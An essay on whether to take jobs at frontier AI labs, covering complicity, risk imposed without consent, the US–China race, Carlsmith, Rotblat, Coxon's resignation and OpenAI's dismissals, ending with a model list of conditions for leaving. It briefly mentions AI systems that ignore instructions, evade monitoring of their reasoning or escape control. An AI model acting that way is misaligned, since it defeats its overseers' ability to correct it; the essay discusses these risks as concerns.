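This formula assigns three times as much blame to the recruiter who believes in the race as to the one who came for the money. That seems unfair, because the believer is trying to prevent a disaster. The best reply is that purpose should count only when it is wrongful, and neither the believer nor the company wants a catastrophe. Shared purpose then scores zero for both recruiters, and they get equal blame. The formula also gives a shared purpose the same weight whether the wrong is trivial or terrible, so it is a rough guide at most.

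Knowledge is easier to judge. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing knowingly is enough for complicity, even if the helper dislikes the wrongdoer's aims. People who join a lab because they have studied the dangers can't plead ignorance, since they know better than almost anyone what they may be contributing to, though good motives can reduce their blame.

Contributions also differ in how direct, frequent and reversible they are. A faster training method may spread to every competitor and stay in use for years, while a company can withdraw a faulty product feature the next day. Other reasons can also outweigh the blame in this account. A doctor may be right to treat patients in a prison camp even if this helps the camp to run.

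### A risk that nobody agreed to

People impose small risks on each other all the time, as when a driver puts pedestrians at risk without their agreement. Most people accept this because the risk is tiny, they benefit from roads themselves, and the law holds drivers to account. The work of frontier labs is very different if the people inside them are right about the danger. A 10% chance of killing everyone amounts to about 800 million deaths on average, and most of the people exposed to it can't vote in the country where the lab operates.

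One objection is that AI labs impose risk on people without their consent. It is stronger if it asks for fair authorisation rather than everyone's consent, since nobody can get the consent of eight billion people and a rule that required it would also forbid driving. A law that sets how much risk a company may take would be one form of fair authorisation, but no American law does this for frontier AI. Most Americans in the poll that Roussel and colleagues cite wanted evidence of safety first, so lab staff can't easily claim that the public would approve if asked.

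The main reply is that refusing to take part doesn't give anyone a choice either. Even if American labs stopped, people would still face a risk from Chinese labs that they haven't agreed to. Someone who can lower the total risk is arguably doing what everyone exposed to it would want.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a capabilities researcher adds three in a million to the chance that an American lab kills everyone, and takes four in a million off the chance that a Chinese lab does. The total risk falls by one in a million, which would save about 8,000 lives on average. If imposing a risk is as bad as failing to prevent one, the researcher should take the job. But if imposing a risk is one and a half times as bad, the three added count as four and a half, which outweighs the four removed, and the researcher should refuse. The two choices are equal when imposing a risk is a third worse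 than failing to prevent one.

Much therefore depends on whether causing harm is worse than allowing it. Glover doubts that it is. Williams thinks the distinction matters a lot but is too unclear to settle hard cases by itself. Most people feel that causing harm is at least somewhat worse, so a small expected reduction in total risk is a weak reason to impose a large new one. If the researcher took ten millionths off the Chinese risk instead of four, imposing a risk would have to be more than three times as bad as allowing one to outweigh the benefit.

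Jim has a justification that the reply lacks, because the villagers understand their situation and beg him to accept the captain's offer. Nobody has asked AI researchers to build superintelligence on their behalf, and the researchers may be wrong about the effects. A lab could partly make up for this lack of consent by supporting laws that let elected governments set the acceptable risk, but people in other countries would still have no say.

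The objection is much weaker against safety work, because a researcher who makes a model less likely to harm people reduces a risk that others have created. The objection applies only to the extent that the research also speeds up the lab.

### The same argument in Beijing

A researcher in Beijing could make the same argument as the American researcher for taking a capabilities job at a Chinese company. She may fear that people could lose control of AI, but expect somebody to build it and trust her own company more than Anthropic or OpenAI. She may also want to prevent an American victory because she thinks it would let one country dictate to all the others.

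If an American and a Chinese researcher each bring their own country's best lab forward by a day, neither country gains on the other, and everyone has a day less to prepare. If Chinese labs also copy half of each American advance, China gains a day and a half while America gains one, so the American lead shrinks by half a day. At that rate of copying, the American's work lengthens the lead only if Chinese researchers match less than half of it with work of their own.

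The American might answer that the woman in Beijing will take her job whatever anybody does in California. Glover discusses a similar problem with the test "what if everyone did that?" He describes the philosopher David Lyons's argument that the test adds nothing once people describe the act fully. A full description includes what others will do, so the test gives the same answer as asking what effect one person has. Versions of the test that leave out other people's behaviour can give terrible advice. A country following one might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed because the others kept their weapons.

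The symmetry shows that the argument gives both sides a reason to speed up, and that people who accept it should want an agreement that would remove that reason for both. Symmetry alone doesn't prove that the American is making a mistake.

A more demanding view, found in some theories of rational choice, is that people should choose as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. This might seem to require Anthropic to leave the race. Carlsmith replies in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that some competitors intend to charge ahead whatever anyone else does, so their choices aren't linked to his in the way the view requires. This answer works well for reckless competitors but less well for the cautious researcher in Beijing, whose reasoning closely resembles the American's. There may not be many people like her, since Chinese frontier labs have mostly treated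 safety as compliance with rules.

A real difference between the two governments can sometimes answer the objection. An American and a Chinese researcher can make the same argument, but if lasting Chinese dominance really would be worse than lasting American dominance, only the American's premise is true. The American should be able to defend this comparison to someone with no loyalty to either country, such as a sceptical Brazilian. That is easiest if the American's main fear is permanent dictatorship, because the strongest evidence concerns how the two states treat their own critics.

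The difference between the two governments does much less to justify joining if the main fear is loss of control, because the labs' precautions then matter more than their governments. The difference also doesn't stop the Chinese researcher from acting on what she believes about America. Even if she is wrong, her work speeds up the race, and an American who provokes more people like her to join has to count that as a harm. An American victory could also be better than a Chinese one but worse than both countries slowing down.

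### Joe Carlsmith's defence of joining

Carlsmith accepted many of these objections and joined Anthropic anyway. In his November 2025 post, he put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He wrote that Anthropic has a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who works there should face this. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. In his view, the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the danger. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway, which is close to what the older chemist told George.

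His reasons for joining mostly concern his own job, which is to help write Claude's instructions. He thinks his background suits the work, and he wants to see how a frontier lab operates from the inside. He thinks well of Anthropic on balance because a frontier lab can study the strongest models, share evidence of danger and support regulation with unusual credibility. But he is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing these things even when they would cripple its business.

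He raises one objection to the job himself, which is that most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He answers that an obedient system can also do terrible harm if its instructions are badly written, as in the story of King Midas. He also expects the line between obeying and disobeying to be blurred in practice.

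One commenter called the post a full justification for not working at Anthropic and complained that Carlsmith had ignored the option of opposing the company, for example by working for an international treaty. The complaint is partly unfair, because Carlsmith supports restraining AI development worldwide and replies that somebody also has to use the extra time to work out how to make AI safe. But he chose not to explain how he compared this job with his alternatives, so readers can't judge the comparison that mattered most to his decision.

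A more serious weakness is that he doesn't argue that the job is permissible. He recognises that it might do good and still break a moral rule, but he offers only a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to work on safety at AI companies. People tend to judge their friends' careers generously, so an outsider should want more than this. The other arguments provide some further support, since his work probably does little to speed up AI, he openly disagrees with much of what his employer does, and he doesn't rely on beating China to justify the job.

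Carlsmith's reputation may matter more than his work. When someone known for taking extinction risk seriously joins a lab, other people may conclude that the lab is safe or that joining is respectable. He wrote the post partly to prevent this, but many people will hear that he joined without reading his reservations. He also arranged to keep writing about AI without needing the company's approval, except about his work there. He accepts that he is adding to a worrying concentration of safety researchers at one company.

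A capabilities researcher can't use Carlsmith's defence, because their work would add directly to a risk that he thinks no company should be able to impose. To justify that work, they would need to show that lengthening the lead prevents something worse, which Carlsmith's post doesn't argue.

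## Set conditions for joining, staying and leaving

A capabilities researcher who can justify the job on safety grounds today may be unable to in a year. China might fall further behind, or the company might no longer pause when its safety tests go badly. The salary, the colleagues and the interesting problems will still be there, so the researcher could easily stay after the reason for joining has gone. Nearly all the physicists who joined the atomic bomb project to beat Hitler kept working on it after Germany surrendered.

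### Los Alamos after the German threat

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, because they feared that Germany would build one first. One of them was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had been working in Britain. In a passage that Miller (2005) quotes, Rotblat explains that he wanted the bomb only to stop Germany from using one. He never imagined that the Allies would use theirs, even against the Germans.

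Rotblat's first warning came in March 1944. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that the project's director, General Leslie Groves, said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat felt betrayed but stayed another nine months. He explains in the biography *Joseph Rotblat* that he couldn't rule out Germany finding a shortcut.

By the end of 1944 there was little reason for that doubt. In November an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg captured German physicists' papers, which showed that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. The German army had lost interest in 1942, after concluding that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. When Rotblat learned that Germany had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project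 on moral grounds.

The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a file of allegations that Rotblat was a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that agents had made up the conversations in it. The chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving, so the official reason was worry about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore didn't hear his argument for leaving, which might have made some of them reconsider.

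Rotblat later asked why the others had stayed. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it. Those who did have scruples most often stayed out of curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some put the debate off until after the war, because the bomb might save American lives by defeating Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

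This account is one man's memory, four decades later, of people who had made the opposite choice, and some of their reasons may have been good. Ending the war with Japan was a serious aim, but it was a new one, so a scientist who had joined to deter Hitler needed to ask whether he would have joined for that.

Scientists who stayed and objected had little success. In June 1945 the physicist James Franck and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory sent the government the Franck Report. It urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan, and warned that a surprise attack would help start an arms race. Four senior project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

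On 17 July, the day after the first test, Leo Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition went through official channels and apparently never reached him. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, so anyone who had postponed the debate until after the test had three weeks to hold it.

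The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Captured papers could show that the German bomb was imaginary, but Chinese labs release strong models every few months, and no single discovery is likely to show that they have dropped out. The assumptions that justify a lab job will more often weaken gradually. Beating Germany would also have removed the main danger that Rotblat feared, but beating China wouldn't remove the danger of losing control of AI, which, unlike a bomb, could act against its builders. Los Alamos was a secret wartime military project, whereas lab staff today can usually resign and give their reasons in public, though many have shares to lose.

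In the comments on 80,000 Hours' 2023 career review, one person asked whether anyone should have joined the Manhattan Project if its physicists had just calculated a 10% chance of igniting the atmosphere. The reply was that a careful AI project, unlike the bomb, might greatly reduce the risk of extinction. The distinction is fair, but it supports working at a company only while that company stays careful, so employees need a way to notice if it stops.

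### How a reason lapses unnoticed

Some experts warned 80,000 Hours that people who join a lab may come to think safety matters less simply because their colleagues think so, without hearing an argument they would now accept. 80,000 Hours hoped that growing concern inside the labs would make this less likely.

That concern has grown, but it may have created a different problem. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, thought people there understood the danger well but had convinced themselves that they had to keep racing. A new employee among them could learn to treat a fear of extinction as a normal part of the job. Coxon also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of China" and of OpenAI, which helped justify pushing ahead. This is one person's account, and he had already decided to leave.

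**Pay and equity.** Shares that vest (become the employee's property) in instalments always give people a reason to stay a little longer. Suppose an engineer receives $100,000 of shares every three months and begins to doubt the job in March. Three more months of work will do little harm and bring in $100,000, so the engineer stays until June, when the same reasoning applies to September. After two years, the engineer has received $800,000 for work they no longer believed in. They might well have refused that deal if offered it all at once.

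Owning shares can also affect what employees believe, because they gain if the company's growth turns out to be good for the world.

80,000 Hours advises people who want to influence a lab to spend almost all their time doing their own job well, since criticism is taken more seriously when it comes from a high performer. The advice is sensible, but it also gives people a reason to hold back their objections until after the next promotion, when they'll have more to lose.

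**Gradual changes of belief.** Someone may join to give safety researchers more time, stay because the team needs them, and later stay because nobody else there would speak up. Each reason may be good, but the second and third might not have been enough to make them join. Beliefs can also change for good reasons, such as when someone sees a lab's safety work up close and becomes less worried. To check whether a change was justified, they can try to name what they learned.

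We can't tell from this evidence how often lab employees lose their original reasons for joining without noticing. It is mostly expert opinion and the recollections of people who left. Employees who never noticed the change can't report it, so the problem could be common or rare.

### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Such tools might include ways to check that every company is keeping to an agreed limit.

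*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list, which had 1,134 signers on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon reached 1,224, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi). Based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind lab.

A signature is weak evidence of whether the signer considers their own job justified. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but wanted a careful plan ready in case governments tried it. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, an OpenAI roboticist wanted America to keep its edge, while an Anthropic manager called the industry's goal "insane and suicidal". Nicholas Joseph, who leads the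 training of Anthropic's base models, signed because a rapid acceleration might be dangerous. That view is consistent with continuing to build the models if he thinks one company stopping alone would achieve little.

Szilard's petition was secret and went against what his superiors wanted. The 2026 letter was public, and Amodei himself signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within about a day, so signing was unlikely to end anyone's career, though the anonymous signers may have been less sure. The letter may have contributed to the pauses at both companies that summer. Its main request needed the government's help, and in September President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

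### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon also signed the letter. He worked on pretraining, which is capabilities work, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, says he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere but came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together.

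On 8 September he resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He objected that a company under pressure to race will eventually have to cut corners. In this report's terms, he still trusted the people but no longer believed that a careful company's lead was enough to make the race safe.

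Coxon said Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any shares vest. He left after four months, so he gave up all his Anthropic equity, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He stayed, and both men could be acting reasonably, since justifying an alignment job requires fewer of the eight premises than justifying a pretraining job.

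Coxon appears to be the only researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September, although some reports gave the impression that several did. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) refers to "public resignations" but names only him. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026) lists 12 public departures over safety or ethics since 2021, and his is the only one from September. The other Anthropic departure on the list is that of Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research and left in February.

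Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Four days after the post, Amodei called for slower development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed with him. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk that began with Coxon and grew when the chief executives spoke. Coxon's influence is hard to separate from that of the July letter or the attack on Hugging Face, and few people who resign can expect such a large audience.

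Leaving a lab also doesn't always mean leaving the race. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. Three people on El Observador's list of former OpenAI staff, Jan Leike, William Saunders and Todor Markov, are listed as Anthropic employees among the letter's signers. Such moves may let safety researchers do better work, but they leave fewer of them at the company they trusted less.

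### OpenAI's dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three other signers, the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

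OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, and denied that it had fired anyone for raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not publish the evidence.

The researchers dispute this. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing and told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI fired him for warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni denies leaking the company's intellectual property. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute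 their dismissals in open letter*, the three say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may know something it can't reveal, or it may have used vague rules to remove critics. Either way, the researchers fear that former colleagues no longer know what they may safely say. Korbak had earlier written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. A new employee shouldn't assume that a company's openness to criticism will last, or rely on informal permission to talk to outsiders.

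### What to write down before joining

Writing down the reasons for joining before accepting the offer, while it is still fairly easy to decline, makes it easier for a candidate to notice later if those reasons no longer hold. The document needs to cover the premises, what would refute them, when to check them, what work the person would refuse to do, and how they could afford to leave and speak out.

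The first step is to list the premises the decision depends on, which for a safety researcher may be only three or four of the eight. The next is to write beside each premise an observation that would be much more likely if the premise were false than if it were true.

Suppose someone is 70% sure that a company is careful, and the company then releases a model that failed one of its own safety tests. If a careful company would do this 5% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time, then

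chance that the company is careful = (0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 19%

A speech about how seriously the company takes safety would barely change the probability that it is careful. If 99% of careful companies and 95% of careless ones would give such a speech, hearing it raises that probability only from 70% to 71%.

The observation also has to be specific enough that a reluctant employee can't explain it away. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Someone who had promised to leave "if the company stops taking catastrophic risk seriously" could argue for months about whether that had happened. The condition "if nobody outside the product teams can block a release"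 is much easier to check.

Reviewing the conditions every six months is reasonable while AI is moving this fast, with an extra review after any serious incident. Scheduled reviews should not fall just before shares vest. A friend outside the company should keep a copy of the conditions and ask at each review whether they have been met. The friend can't see confidential information, so as many conditions as possible should rely on public facts.

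**Limits on the work** are tasks that the person will refuse even if the other conditions still hold. NDTV Profit's *'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026) describes a thread in which Coxon asked lab researchers to think about whether they would launch large reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding its successes, on systems whose reasoning nobody understands well. Launching such runs is a good candidate for the list. Telling the manager about the limits before starting makes a later refusal less of a surprise.

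**Money.** 80,000 Hours recommends saving enough to cover at least 6 to 12 months of living costs. It also helps to spend no more than a lower-paid job could support, and to count unvested shares as worth nothing when deciding whether to stay. People on American work visas should check how much time they would get to find another employer after leaving, which is usually 60 days for the most common skilled-worker visa.

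**Legal freedom to speak.** Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, according to El Observador. At the time, people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. Candidates should ask for both the employment contract and the exit agreement, and have a lawyer read them. If the job involves outside evaluators, they should get written rules on what they may share and who approves it. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but it doesn't give every engineer the right to publish what they know.

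### One candidate's conditions

Ruth is an imaginary engineer with an offer to make training runs more efficient at an American frontier lab. She expects to start in January 2027. This is a capabilities job, so the safety case for taking it depends on all eight premises. She believes them, though she is only 70% sure that this lab would use a lead well. Her greatest fear is loss of control.

| Premise | What would change her mind | Where she will look |
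|---|---|---|
| China is a near rival | The best Chinese models are more than 18 months behind at two reviews in a row | Epoch AI's index |
| A longer lead is safer | As the gap widens, Chinese labs cut the safety tests they used to run | Their published model reports |
| A Chinese lead would be worse | Chinese labs match hers at keeping models under control | Outside grades and tests |
| Seeking dominance doesn't backfire | China sabotages an American lab, or Washington makes permanent superiority its goal | News and official documents |
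| Slowing down wouldn't do better | The two governments agree on limits they can check, or her lab lobbies against a workable American limit | Treaty texts and lobbying records |
| This lab's lead serves safety | It is three months ahead of every competitor for at least four months and slows no research, or it releases a model that failed its own tests | Release dates, risk reports and what she sees at work |
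| She changes the outcome | Her manager could replace her within a month with someone as good | A direct question at each review |
| The work is permissible | She can no longer describe it honestly to her friend Tom and defend it | A conversation with Tom |

Ruth writes that she won't remove monitoring from a model, won't help hide a test result, and won't work on letting AI systems design their successors unless an outside evaluator can inspect the project. She tells her future manager about these limits. Tom, a hospital engineer with no stake in AI, keeps a copy, and he and Ruth will meet on 30 June and 15 December.

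Her living costs are $6,000 a month, so she needs $72,000 in savings to cover a year. She has $40,000 and plans to save the other $32,000 before June, without counting any shares. She signs the contract once a lawyer tells her that it lets her criticise the company after she leaves, as long as she doesn't reveal confidential information.

Suppose that on 30 June her lab has held a four-month lead over every competitor since February. It has not slowed any research, and it has used the lead to start its next training run early. The sixth premise has then failed the test she set. If the lab had instead delayed the run by two months to fix problems that evaluators found, she would have had good reason to raise her estimate above 70%.

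Ruth tells Tom she'd still like to stay, because she now knows the right people and could push for change from inside. Tom points out that this reason isn't in the document and asks whether she would have taken the job for it alone. She says she would have joined the security team for it, but not the team that makes training faster. She asks for a transfer and sets a deadline of 31 July. Her next shares vest on 15 August, and she writes down that she won't wait for them.
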